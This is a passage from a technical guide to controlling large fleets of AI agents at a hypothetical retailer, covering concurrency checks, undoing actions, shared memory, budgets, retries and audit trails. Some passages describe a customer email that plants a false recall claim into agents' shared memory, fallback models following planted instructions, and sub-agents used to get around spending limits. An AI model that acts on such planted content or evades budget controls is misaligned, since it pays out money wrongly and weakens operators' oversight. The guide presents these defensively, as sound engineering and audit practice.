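WHERE order_id = 'K1047'
  AND refunded + 60 <= paid
  AND on_hold = false;
```

If the phone agent has already refunded the order, the condition is false and the gateway rejects the refund. A corrected address does not affect this check. The gateway runs the instruction before paying the refund, as it does with the refund allowance.

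The researchers also tested checking and writing in separate steps, the mistake that lets agents overspend the refund allowance. When they changed the data between the two steps, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. The conditions must also be complete, because they stopped none of the five further hazards they didn't mention. For example, if the retailer keeps fraud warnings in a different table, the instruction above won't detect a new one.

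Where a version check is the better choice, the harness should supply the version number. In 43.7% of its proposals, the small model Phi-4-mini wrote a different version number from the one it had been given. Sometimes the record had since advanced to the number the model wrote, so the check passed and an outdated change went through. Across three small models, this allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the harness kept track of the number.

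### What a checker cannot see

A database can easily check one record, but catching a mistake like the canary requires knowing everything an agent has read. Khan's S-Bus is a server that logs each agent's requests for shared data. When an agent tries to save a change, the server rejects it if any other data the agent requested has changed since the agent read it. The agents need no special code.

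A model can also rely on text from earlier in the conversation, so a log of only the current step's requests can miss items it used. In Khan's measurements, 73.9% of agents' references to shared items had no matching request in the same step. A log kept for the whole session contained 99.8% of the items agents said they had used. Khan lowers this estimate of the log's coverage to under 70% because agents claim to use items they don't. That adjustment seems mistaken, because a false claim doesn't show that the log missed a real read. The number of items agents used without saying so is unknown.

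An agent can also read shared data and report it to another agent without changing anything. In Khan's other study, one version of the restart method checked only agents that were about to save a change. In 3% of sessions on one workload, an agent passed on outdated information without being checked. At the retailer, a stock agent could tell a sales agent that a kettle is available when it no longer is.

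Checks lead to many retries when many agents want to change the same item. When 16 agents shared a single item on S-Bus, 87% of attempts to save failed. If failures were independent, an agent would need 22 attempts for a 95% chance of success. At one tool call every 15 seconds, that takes more than five minutes. Busy items such as the stock count therefore need a short database instruction that adds or subtracts, instead of a model that reads the number, calculates a new one and writes it back.

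Keeping every agent's changes isn't always desirable either. Khan had four agents revise one shared document, such as a plan for rebalancing investments. When S-Bus retried failed changes, all 90 final documents contained contradictions because each agent added its own version of the plan, compared with 77 of 90 when later changes overwrote earlier ones. If several agents have to agree on one answer, one of them, or a person, should decide it.

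### Conflicts in existing software

Khan reports that four agents writing to one item without checks silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials of a small test. The section the paper cites for this describes a different case, with no conflicts, so the details of the test are unclear. The verification study has a better-documented example from Letta, a system for giving agents memory. In each of six rounds, four agents each tried to add a step to a shared plan, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent a separate section.

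The order of actions can go wrong even with one agent. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, runs the tool calls from a single model response at the same time. Khan gave a model five tools that had to run in sequence to launch a database. The framework completed the fastest call first, which directed live traffic to a database that didn't exist yet. The conversation record still listed the results in the right order, so a developer reading it wouldn't have noticed the error. The delays and effects were simulated, but the framework and the model's calls were real. Running the calls in sequence removed the problem in all 33 cases.

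The evidence is mixed on how common these failures are. Yang and colleagues link stale reads to misalignment between agents, a category that accounts for 36.9% of the failures in a well-known collection. Khan's detector found no stale reads in the 600 records it could interpret, about half of that collection. Most of the recorded systems send messages and rarely edit shared data. This suggests that the 36.9% mainly reflects other kinds of misunderstanding, and that a company whose agents share little data has less to fix than the retailer, whose agents share nearly everything.

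### Undoing what agents have done

The inverse of an action often has to be prepared before the action runs. Once an agent has deleted a database, for example, the system has no record of what it contained. CoAgent therefore divides every tool that makes changes into three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, such as a copy of the database, the second makes the change, and the third can reverse it. All 12 such tools in the cluster experiment had a working inverse.

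How to undo a change depends on the kind of change. If an agent sets a price to $55, restoring the old price is enough, provided nobody has changed it since. But suppose an agent wrongly subtracts three kettles from a stock of 40, and another agent then sells two, leaving 35. Setting the stock back to 40 would erase the sale. Adding three gives the correct stock of 38.

Some actions have no inverse, and the most anyone can do is compensate for them. CoAgent classes payments and external emails this way. For the retailer, the possibilities look roughly like this:

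| Action | Possible correction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Change a price | Restore the old price | Orders placed at the wrong price |
| Delete a customer record | Restore a saved copy | A permanent loss if no copy exists |
| Order goods from a supplier | Cancel, if the supplier agrees | Fees, or goods already on their way |
| Pay a refund | Ask the customer to return the money | The payment, if the customer refuses |
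| Send an email | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient did after reading it |
| Disclose personal data | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient's knowledge of it |

CoAgent holds back an action that cannot be undone until every agent earlier in the order has finished. This is safe for a short job with two agents, but it would make the retailer's refunds wait for agents handling unrelated complaints. The retailer can get most of the benefit by putting irreversible steps last and checking that their conditions still hold immediately before taking them.

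Undoing one change may also invalidate other agents' work. Suppose a stock agent records that 200 kettles will arrive on Friday, and a sales agent promises them to customers. If somebody then withdraws the delivery notice, the promises have no basis. Khan tested this with a planner, an executor that acted on the plan, and a supervisor that could cancel it. In 600 sessions, the supervisors cancelled 120 plans. A system that removed only the plan always left the executor's work in place, while one that tracked which work depended on which plan always removed both. Such tracking works only while the dependent work can still be undone, so the sales agent should confirm the delivery before it emails anyone.

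This also limits what the retailer can do about payments made by a refund agent it has withdrawn. Staff can correct the order records, cancel any payments the payment company hasn't yet sent, and list the rest. A person then has to decide which customers to ask for the money back.

### One false entry in a common memory

Many agents also share a memory, a store of notes that one agent writes and others read later. A false note can mislead every agent that reads it, even when there is no conflict over timing. Suppose a customer's email claims that a kettle model is under recall and that buyers can get a refund without returning it. The agent handling the complaint saves this as a fact, and the other refund agents find the note and follow it. If 5% of refunds concerned that kettle, the agents could pay out about $2,900 an hour because of one email. Neither the database nor the payment limit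 would prevent this, since the note would be stored correctly and each $60 payment would be within the limit.

A model can also save something it made up, so a false entry can appear without anyone planting it. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that nearly all the agents it tested were highly vulnerable to adopting false group memories of facts that anyone could check. They were most susceptible on ambiguous or specialised subjects, which include much of a retailer's internal knowledge.

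False content can still spread when agents' memory is switched off. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how it also spreads through messages and tool inputs. The survey cites an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory tool. Some still passed the goals on to later agents through shared files.

The first defence is to label each entry with its source. The recall note should show that it came from a customer's email, which agent saved it and when. If a second agent repeats the note, its entry should point back to the first so that readers don't mistake two copies of one claim for independent evidence.

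A shared memory can accept false claims even when its sources agree. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested memories that accept a claim when sources agree, when it fits existing entries, or when its source has authority. Each rule admitted false claims, which then appeared in the answers of agents that used the memory. The form of the second source affected whether a claim was accepted more than the claim's truth did, even when that source was a perfect copy of the first.

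Write permissions limit which agents can damage shared state. At the retailer, only the product safety team's system should be able to record a recall, and other agents should only be able to suggest one. Stopping agents from writing at all is blunter. In one setting of the same benchmark, where agents shared everything, it removed most of what one family of models contributed and prevented at most one false entry.

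Each entry also needs an expiry date that suits its subject. A note about a delivery delay might last two days, and one about a customer's preferred language might last a year. MemClaw, a commercial memory service described in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), tracks which version of a fact is current, where it came from, who may read it and how it may pass between agents. Some facts shouldn't be in the memory. An agent that needs to know what a customer paid should read the order, because a saved copy is never more accurate and may be out of date.

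Quarantine keeps a new entry away from other agents until a person or a program has checked it. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) automates this with a self-consistency test, which generally means asking a model the same question several times and seeing whether its answers agree. On two collections of real conversations, the system reduced memory contamination by 31.8% and 26.6% with one model, so most of the false entries still got in. It did much better on a third, specialised test, where contamination fell to 1.2% and it kept every true fact. Its main drawback was that it was more likely to reject facts that the conversation had only implied. A self-consistency test also gives little protection against the recall email, because a model asked five times what the email says will give the same answer each time. For claims that can trigger payments, the retailer should check the official recall list.

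Removing a false entry after agents have used it is harder. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that current systems have little support for withdrawing an entry together with everything that agents derived from it. If one agent has summarised the recall note in a weekly report, and another has turned the report into advice for new complaints, deleting the note leaves the report and the advice in place. If agents save the IDs of the entries they relied on, staff can quarantine the note and everything derived from it, then list the refunds that depended on them.

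## Distributing work, models and spending among agents

Two agents that never touch the same record can still interfere with each other because they share money and machines. The control plane has to divide up model requests, tokens, money, calls to rate-limited services, computers, and human reviewers' time.

A budget is the natural control for money because the retailer can spend tomorrow what it doesn't spend today. Unused capacity can't be saved. If the payment company accepts 300 requests a minute and the agents make 100, nobody can use the other 200 later, so capacity needs a queue and a rule about who goes first. Tokens need both controls because model providers usually charge for them and limit how many a customer can use per minute.

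Spending can grow very fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. Fortune (2026) put the mid-August figure at a little over $600. That growth roughly fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Fortune (2026) also reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months.

The retailer spends much less per agent. If its agents make one model request for every tool call, or 2.88 million a day, at an average of half a cent each, the bill is $14,400 a day, or $28.80 per agent. At that rate, the model use of OpenAI's median researcher costs the same as that of 83 of the retailer's agents combined.

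### Choosing a model for each request

Suppose a small model costs a quarter of a cent per request and a large one costs 1.5 cents. Sending every request to the large model would cost $43,200 a day, compared with $7,200 for the small one. The retailer's $14,400 comes from sending 80% of requests to the small model and the rest to the large one. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that companies are moving work between expensive models and cheaper open-source ones.

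A router, usually part of the gateway in front of the models, chooses which model handles each request. It should apply data rules first, because choosing by price first could send data to a provider that isn't allowed to receive it. If a contract allows customers' addresses to go only to providers in Europe, the router excludes all other providers' models for any request containing an address. It then excludes models that are down or at their limit, and picks the cheapest remaining one that can do the job.

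Judging difficulty is harder, because the router has to choose a model before any model has done the work. The simplest method is to route by type of task, sending order lookups to the small model and disputes to the large one. Another is to send every request to the small model first and pass its failures to the large one. If 20% fail, the average request costs 0.25 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.55 cents, slightly more than if the router always chose the right model. This stays cheaper than always using the large model until the small model fails on about 83% of requests.

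The saving depends on a check that detects bad answers. One wrong $60 refund costs as much as 4,000 requests to the large model, so the retailer should probably use the large model for any decision to pay out money.

### When the first choice is unavailable

If a provider fails, the router sends requests to a second model, but engineers probably wrote and tested the agent's instructions with the first one. The second model might write "giftcard" where the first writes "gift_card", or miss details from earlier in a long conversation. It might also be more likely to follow an instruction planted in a customer's email.

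The gateway's fixed rules still apply, so the $200 refund cap holds whichever model is running. Anything that relied on the usual model's judgement, such as noticing that a complaint looks fraudulent, becomes less certain. The retailer can test the fallback in advance with the example requests it wrote for its policy, and send the fallback 1% of ordinary traffic all year to find differences before an outage. It could also lower the cap to $100 while the fallback is in use. If the only available model isn't approved for customer data, the request has to wait.

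The fallback may also have too little capacity. *ContinuityBench* (2026) moved 100 simultaneous requests to a provider that allowed 15 a minute. The provider refused most of them, and the clients retried them all at the same fixed interval. These repeated waves of requests kept the limit from resetting and crashed the proxy that relayed them. The recommended fix is exponential backoff with jitter, which means waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay so that clients don't retry together. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of such failures, lists the same problem, but its evidence is the ContinuityBench test.

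Backoff doesn't add capacity, though. With a limit of 15 requests a minute, 100 requests take nearly seven minutes even if they are perfectly spaced. If the retailer's 2,000 requests a minute moved to a provider that accepted 500, three-quarters would have to wait or fail, and more would arrive every minute. Someone should decide beforehand which requests get through.

### Budgets inside budgets

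Suppose the retailer allows $20,000 a day for models. For simplicity, every agent costs the average $28.80.

| Team | Agents | Usual cost per day | Daily allowance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payments (refund agents) | 40 | $1,152 | $1,700 |
| Other customer service | 160 | $4,608 | $6,000 |
| Stock and purchasing | 150 | $4,320 | $5,000 |
| Pricing | 100 | $2,880 | $3,200 |
| Accounts | 50 | $1,440 | $1,600 |
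| Shared reserve | | | $2,500 |
| Total | 500 | $14,400 | $20,000 |

The refund agents get the largest margin, at nearly 50%, because nobody can predict how many kettles will arrive cracked. Accounts gets 11%, since its work is predictable and can wait a day.

Within each team, the retailer also caps spending per task and per agent. A typical complaint takes 20 model requests and costs 10 cents, so the cap for each task is $1. The cap for each agent is $60 a day, about twice what an agent usually spends. Every request has to fit within all four limits, so an agent with 30 cents left on its task can spend only 30 cents on it, even if its team has $400 left. The 40 refund agents' caps add up to $2,400, which is more than their team's $1,700 limit. The retailer deliberately allows this because agents are rarely all busy at once and the team's limit still holds.

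These budgets cover only the cost of running the models. Refunds come out of their own allowance.

### How sub-agents get around a limit

If every new agent automatically receives its own $60, an agent can get around its limit by starting others. A parent and its 20 sub-agents can together spend $1,260. If each sub-agent starts five more, the group has 121 agents and can spend $7,260, over a third of the company's daily budget, without any agent exceeding its limit.

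The remedy is to take each sub-agent's allowance out of its parent's. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires the children's allowances to add up to no more than the parent's. *Concordat* (2026), a system for writing agent programs, splits the budget this way when an agent delegates work, and a child can't be unlimited where its parent is limited. One early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $60 could hand over minus $10 and end up with $70. The developers fixed this in the next version.

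Sub-agents that share one undivided budget can overspend if they check it at the same moment, as with the refund allowance. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, gave three sub-agents a shared cap of 60 units, where each model call cost 23. In all 30 trials, all three checked the budget before any had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69 units. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the error happens but are little evidence of how often it does.

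Khan also tried reserving an estimated 31 units before each call. With a lock on the shared budget of 60 units, only one of the three sub-agents ran, although two would have cost 46. When Khan instead divided the budget equally, each sub-agent had 20 units and none could start. Raising the cap to 100 let all three run. A strict cap therefore needs some slack, or it will block work the company could afford.

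Timeouts can also cause overspending. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a parent that splits a budget for two payments between sub-agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the reply gets lost, so the system declares A dead and returns its share to the parent. B spends that share, and then A's payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments from a budget for two. As with an unanswered refund, A's share should have stayed reserved.

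They also prove that if agents must keep spending while cut off from one another, someone has to divide the money among them beforehand. Dividing the refund allowance would have left some of it unused, so the choice depends on whether unused money is worse than agents that stop when they can't reach the shared account.

### Charging before or after the call

Many tools measure a call's cost only after it returns. Khan ran a looping task under five common controls, and spending exceeded the cap under all five in all 30 trials. Three of the controls limited steps instead of dollars, and the other two tracked dollars but allowed one call too many. In a related test, step limits let spending reach about 14 times the cap.

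One extra call per agent may not matter much. If each of the retailer's 500 agents made one more request to the large model, the excess would be $7.50. Reserving the money first is more useful when single calls are expensive or the budget is small. However, Khan's default estimate reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. Counting tokens exactly brought this ratio close to 1, but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call. Khan warns that reservations can still fall short for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit may not cover.

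### Rate limits, queues and priorities

Suppose the payment company accepts 300 requests a minute. The refund agents need about 60, while the accounts agents could use all 300. The retailer can reserve 100 for the refund agents and let the accounts agents use the other 200, plus any reserved requests the refund agents aren't using. All the gateway's servers must share one count, because two servers that each allowed 300 requests would let the agents send 600.

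A queue that serves requests in order of arrival can leave short requests waiting behind long ones. Suppose a ten-minute report reaches a single machine just before 30 customer replies that take five seconds each. The replies wait more than 11 minutes on average. If the replies go first, they wait a little over a minute on average, and the report starts two and a half minutes later. *Justitia* (2025) points out that the main programs for serving models use order of arrival and have this problem.

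Treating every request equally can also be unfair to agents. An accounts agent that splits a job into 50 parallel requests gets 50 places in the queue, while a refund agent working step by step gets one. Justitia therefore shares capacity by agent, and aims to limit how much any agent is delayed compared with an equal share. *Astraea* (2025) also accounts for the time agents spend waiting for tools, which is often much longer than the time the model spends working.

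*HexAGenT* (2026) schedules whole workflows instead of single calls. It finished 95% of workflows on time with deadlines that were, on average, 20.1% tighter than the best alternatives needed. For 99% of workflows, the deadlines were 33.0% tighter. The larger gain for the slowest cases matters for agents because one late step delays every step after it. But these schedulers run inside the system that serves the model, so a company that buys access from a provider can only control the order in which its own gateway sends requests.

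Always putting urgent work first would leave accounts idle on every busy day. To prevent this, the gateway can raise a request's priority the longer it waits, or guarantee each team a small share. *ProServe* (2025) gives more weight to meeting the deadlines of important clients. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) simulates up to ten priority levels, each with some spare capacity. The levels can't share spare capacity, so the retailer might start with only three: a customer is waiting, needed today, and overnight.

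When one agent asks another for help, the priority of its task should also pass to the second agent. If a refund agent asks a stock agent whether a replacement kettle is available, and the stock agent's requests count as overnight work, the customer has to wait for the overnight queue.

Reviewers need the same treatment. One person handles 60 refund reviews an hour. If a faulty rule sent 10% of refunds for review, 96 would arrive each hour, and 288 would be waiting after eight hours. The retailer should put cases where a customer is waiting ahead of routine ones, and limit how many cases each team can send. Otherwise agents that ask for help too readily will use up the reviewer's day.

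### Retries that prolong an overload

Retrying a failed request is sensible when the failure is random, but during a fault it adds load to a service that is already struggling. The effect compounds when several layers of software each retry. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, each layer allows *n* retries and there are *d* layers, the load on the last service can rise by a factor of up to

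((1 − *p*^(*n*+1)) / (1 − *p*))^*d*.

An agent system can easily have three layers that retry failed requests: the library that calls the model, the gateway, and the orchestrator that reassigns failed tasks. If each layer allows three retries, together they multiply the number of requests by an average of 2.85 when 30% of attempts fail and 6.59 when half do. If every attempt fails, each layer makes four attempts, and one request becomes 64. It is usually best to let only one layer retry.

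In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed that retries can keep a service down after the original cause is gone. They ran open models on one graphics processor with vLLM, a widely used serving program. The request rate started at 60% of capacity, rose to 270% for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60% for 12 minutes. Each client gave up on an attempt after two minutes and retried up to three times.

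Without retries, the service recovered within nine minutes of the surge, but with retries it delivered none of the requests that arrived in the following 12 minutes. Retries turned each request into four, so a load of 60% of capacity became 240%. After a smaller surge, at 150% of capacity, the service recovered despite the retries.

Cancelling the work when the client gave up raised delivery to between 12% and 38% but never restored the service. The queue was about two minutes long, so a retry typically reached the processor less than half a second before its deadline. The engine started processing the prompt, the client gave up, and the next retry joined the back of the queue. In detailed traces of one model, abandoned requests accounted for 79% to 85% of the prompt processing.

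Two other remedies worked. A retry budget, which capped retries at 10% of first attempts, restored the service but delivered only about half the requests from the surge. Attaching each retry to the work already in progress for the same request delivered every request, though up to half of those from the surge came late. This method failed when work was cancelled immediately, because the retry then had nothing to join. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling fixed that.

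The retailer's refund agents need every answer, so attaching each retry to the original request suits them. A pricing agent can skip a round, so a retry budget is enough. Attaching works only if each retry carries the same ID as the original. In Zhang and Wang's test, OpenAI's standard Python library didn't send an ID unless the caller added one.

The experiment used one version of vLLM and artificial prompts, so the exact percentages may not apply to other deployments. The collapse also required a backlog about as long as the client's timeout. With a ten-minute timeout, the same cycle would need a backlog of roughly ten minutes to start.

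### Money spent without progress

Amazon used Anthropic's Claude to match author records against product listings. The job cost $1.8 million, ran 860% over budget, went unnoticed for five months and failed, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*. If $1.8 million was the full cost, the original budget was about $190,000, and stopping the job at twice that amount would have saved over $1.4 million. TechRadar's *Amazon admits it accidentally shelled out $1.8 million for Claude* describes two more overruns at the company, of $541,000 and $134,000.

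Khan collected 63 confirmed overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. A wider list of 110 entries also includes missing features. Retry loops were the largest group in that list, with 27 entries, while 22 involved costs that users couldn't see properly and 11 involved delegation. Two people sorting the entries often disagreed about the groups. Because Khan searched specifically for failures, the list can't show how common overruns are. One Claude Code user lost $235 in four days to a loop in the feature that shortens long conversations.

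Each round of an agent's loop costs more than the last because the harness resends the whole conversation. If every round adds 1,000 tokens, a task of 20 rounds sends 210,000 tokens in total. A task stuck in a loop for 200 rounds sends 20.1 million, about 96 times as many for ten times the rounds. Discounts for repeated text lower the cost, but it still grows faster than the number of rounds.

Each kind of failure shows up in different figures, and some of the usual ones stay normal:

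| Failure | What changes | What can look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Loop without progress | Cost per completed task; identical tool calls | Requests per minute |
| Retries during a fault | Attempts per completed request; length of the queue | New tasks per minute |
| Low-priority work ahead of urgent work | Waiting time of urgent tasks | Average waiting time; total work done |
| Agents competing for one quota | Refusals by one service, in several teams at once | Each team's own use |

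A stuck refund agent makes four tool calls a minute, just like a healthy one, so the retailer should measure cost per finished complaint. During a retry storm, the serving program vLLM can undercount its own work, because it counts a prompt only when the first piece of the answer appears. Zhang and Wang found that its counter missed a third to half of the prompt work in their traces with cancellation. An operator watching that counter could wrongly conclude that the processor had spare capacity.

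### Stopping a half-finished task

Suppose an agent is replacing a customer's cracked kettle. It cancels the old order, but before it creates the new one, its team's budget runs out and the gateway refuses its next model request. The refusal saves the retailer a few cents but leaves the customer without a replacement or a refund.

It is better to check the budget before a task starts, so that there is no half-finished work to clean up. In one of Khan's tests, software with a five-cent cap completed 22 of 40 small tasks and refused the other 18 before they started. It spent 4.04 cents, and the rest would have paid for about five more tasks, which is a modest loss for avoiding that cleanup.

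When a team's allowance runs out, the gateway can therefore refuse new tasks but let existing ones finish from the shared reserve. If all 500 agents each had ten requests left in their current task, finishing would cost about $25. Even if each used its full $1 task limit, the total would be $500, a fifth of the reserve. If the whole company is running short, the accounts team should stop taking new work first and the refunds team last.

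The limit on a single task still has to be a hard stop, because an agent stuck in a loop never finishes. When a task reaches the limit, the harness should save a list of the completed steps from its own log, which needs no further model request, and pass the task to a person.

The retailer's own limits also need to take effect before the provider's. If a prepaid account runs out, every agent that uses it stops at once, whatever its priority. Automatic top-ups avoid that but remove the limit. In *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a chief executive whose weekend of coding cost $1,000, charged to a card set to renew automatically. It is safer to let the person on duty raise a limit once, by a fixed amount, after looking at what the agents have finished since the last increase.

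## Recording what agents did so that it can be audited

An auditor who finds a $60 refund in the accounts will want to know who made it, on whose behalf, what the agent knew at the time, which version of the policy allowed it and what happened as a result. The system has to record most of this when the refund is made, because a week later the order record has changed, the prompt is gone and the policy may have been revised twice.

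### The fields of a record

| Question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent's identity, and the versions of its instructions, model and harness |
| For whom? | The team or person whose authority it used, the agents that passed on the work, any approval |
| On what information? | The ID, source and version of each item it read |
| Under which policy? | The policy version and its decision |
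| With what effect? | The tool, its inputs, its reply and a confirmation from outside |

Suppose an agent called mail-03 reads the email about the cracked kettle and opens a complaint. An orchestrator assigns the complaint to refund-17, which pays. The record of the payment might look like this:

```
record:     r-9003
trace:      t-4471  (everything done for this complaint)
parent:     r-9002
time:       2026-12-05 14:03:22 UTC, gateway clock
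agent:      refund-17; instructions v31; large model; harness v8
authority:  payments team; order K1047 only, up to $60
approval:   none required
inputs:     email e-5521, from customer, untrusted
            order K1047, version 12: paid $60, refunded $0
action:     issue_refund, K1047, $60, original_card
policy:     refunds v14, allowed
effect:     payment company confirmation P-88213
            order K1047 now version 13: refunded $60
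```

The trace number is the same on every record for the complaint, and the parent number points to the step before:

| Record | Parent | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-9001 | None | mail-03 | Read email e-5521 and opened the complaint |
| r-9002 | r-9001 | orchestrator-01 | Assigned the complaint to refund-17 |
| r-9003 | r-9002 | refund-17 | Refunded $60 |

An auditor who starts from the payment company's confirmation can follow the parents back to the customer's email. If r-9002 were missing, the payment would appear to begin with refund-17.

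The gateway and the harness should write these records, since a model's account of what it read or why it acted can be wrong. The gateway should make two entries for each payment, one before it sends the request and one after it receives the reply. If it crashes in between, the second entry will be missing, and an operator will know to ask the payment company whether the payment went through.

### Why a transcript is not enough

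A simpler plan is to save each agent's whole conversation. That works fairly well for short tasks, such as a complaint handled in five rounds. But in longer tasks the harness keeps changing what the model can see, and the saved conversation doesn't show those changes.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls each such movement of information a state transfer and lists eight kinds: reading something from outside, assembling the prompt, summarising old conversation, saving to memory, merging memories, acting, restoring an earlier state, and delegating to another agent. Much of the paper surveys experiments on how these transfers go wrong.

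When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which can leave out users' instructions. In one experiment, the summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. Suppose an employee tells an agent not to refund a table until the customer sends a photograph, the summary omits this, and the agent issues the refund without one. The full transcript would contain both the instruction and the refund, so the agent would seem to have ignored an instruction that was no longer in the model's context. Recording the constraints before and after each summary would make the cause clear.

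Merging memories can remove the source of a claim and lead the next agent to treat a customer's statement about a recall as company knowledge. One group of researchers found this kind of loss in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model they tested. When they labelled each memory with how much authority its source had, the resulting unauthorised actions stopped.

Delegating work to another agent splits the evidence between two transcripts, because the second agent's transcript begins with whatever the first one passed on. An agent that restarts after a crash may obtain a new single-use token for an action a manager has already approved, and so carry out the action twice under one approval. To prevent this, the system has to count how many times it has used each approval and store the count outside the prompt.

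The server that runs the model keeps intermediate results in a cache to save time. Researchers cancelled part of an agent's work and removed it from the conversation, but left the cache in place. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover data changed a later decision. Rebuilding the cache fixed all of them. A transcript can't reveal this fault, so the record of a restored state needs to include the cache's ID as well. Where a commercial provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording that fact.

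They then built a harness layer that writes a record at each of the eight transfers, and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half of the runs were ordinary, and the rest contained planted faults, 20 of each of six kinds: injected instructions with a forged source, lost constraints, lost memory labels, reused approvals, incomplete restoration and sub-agents exceeding their permissions.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Ordinary runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
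|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard agent traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, plus checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed checks missed only constraints that were lost through paraphrasing in a summary. The links from inputs to outputs were the most useful fields. Without them, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

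These records were designed to expose the kinds of faults that were planted, so a score near 100% isn't surprising. Because the faults were planted, the test also can't show how common they are in real deployments. The low scores of the other two logs are more informative, because they show that a company that records only tool calls will often know that an agent did something wrong without being able to find out why. Causes have also been hard to find in existing transcripts. On a well-known collection of failures in groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases.

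### A common format for traces

If each team invents its own field names in its records, nobody can follow a complaint from one team's agents to another's. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the measurements that software produces, has been working on common field names for agents' records.

A span is a timed record of one operation, with its own ID and its parent's. The spans from one job form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define operations such as "invoke_agent", "chat" (a model request) and "execute_tool", with standard fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model and the tokens used. Honeycomb, which sells software for viewing traces, advises having the calling agent emit the "invoke_agent" span and the called agent emit spans for everything it then does, under its own name. In the kettle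 case, the orchestrator would emit a span for invoking refund-17, and the spans for refund-17's model requests and refund would appear beneath it.

A trace can follow the conventions and still be a poor audit record. The conventions always require the operation and the model provider when an agent is invoked, but they require the agent's name, ID and version only when these are available. Recording the text of messages and instructions is opt-in. That is sensible for privacy, but unless someone switches it on or saves the text elsewhere, there will be no record of what the agent read. The standard fields for an agent span also omit the policy version, the approval and the person on whose authority the agent acted. The retailer can add its own fields for these, and should make them compulsory for refunds.

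The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model provider, 1.39 added names for MCP calls, and 1.41 split agent invocations into remote and local. The conventions have since moved from OpenTelemetry's main collection to a separate repository, according to *Moved*, OpenTelemetry's notice on the old page. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, reported that they still had the status "Development" in August 2026.

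The format is usable if the retailer records which version each span follows. OpenTelemetry tells software that already emits version 1.36 or earlier to keep doing so by default. Two agents in one company may therefore use different names for the same thing, and a search for the new name will miss, without warning, the records that use the old one.

### Making later changes visible

Someone who has misused an agent has a reason to edit its records. A hash chain makes such edits detectable because each record includes the hash (a short fingerprint) of the one before.

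Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to compute by hand. The simplified hash used here is the last three digits of the previous hash times 7 plus the refund in dollars, and the chain starts from 000.

| Record | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | $60 | 7 × 0 + 60 = 60 | 060 |
| 2 | $190 | 7 × 60 + 190 = 610 | 610 |
| 3 | $45 | 7 × 610 + 45 = 4,315 | 315 |

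The gateway then sends the latest hash, 315, to another place, such as an account that the retailer's outside auditor controls.

Suppose a thief changes the second refund to $90 to hide $100:

1. The calculation for record 2 now gives 510, but the record still contains 610, so the edit is visible.
2. If the thief changes 610 to 510, record 3 no longer fits. Its hash should be 7 × 510 + 45 = 3,615, or 615, and it contains 315.
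3. If the thief changes that to 615 as well, the log is consistent again. But the auditor holds 315.

Deleting record 2 also fails, because the chain then ends in 465 instead of 315. With this toy function, though, the thief could make the chain end in 315 again by also changing the third refund to $745. Real logs use SHA-256 because nobody knows a practical way to make altered records produce the original hash with it.

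The stored hash protects only the records made before it. If the retailer sends a hash every minute, somebody could still rewrite up to a minute's records, about 2,000, without detection. An administrator who controls both the log and the hash store can rewrite both, so the hash store needs a different owner. Each gateway server can keep its own chain so that the servers don't all have to wait to write to a single one.

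Recording takes little time. In Shah and Kathrotia's system, writing a record and running its fixed checks took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight transfers and 81.6 microseconds for summaries. They also describe the Agent Flight Recorder, which chains agents' actions and groups them into batches. On artificial workloads, it detected edits, deletions, reordering and attempts to maintain two versions of the history.

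A valid chain proves that nobody has altered the records since the hash was stored, but not that the records are accurate or complete. If a faulty gateway wrote $60 for a payment of $600, the chain would preserve the wrong number. An action that was never recorded leaves no gap in the chain, and numbering the records wouldn't reveal the omission, because an unrecorded action never receives a number.

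### The files missing from Copilot's log

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's files. According to Microsoft's documentation, a field in the audit log should list every file, email or other resource Copilot accessed to answer a question.

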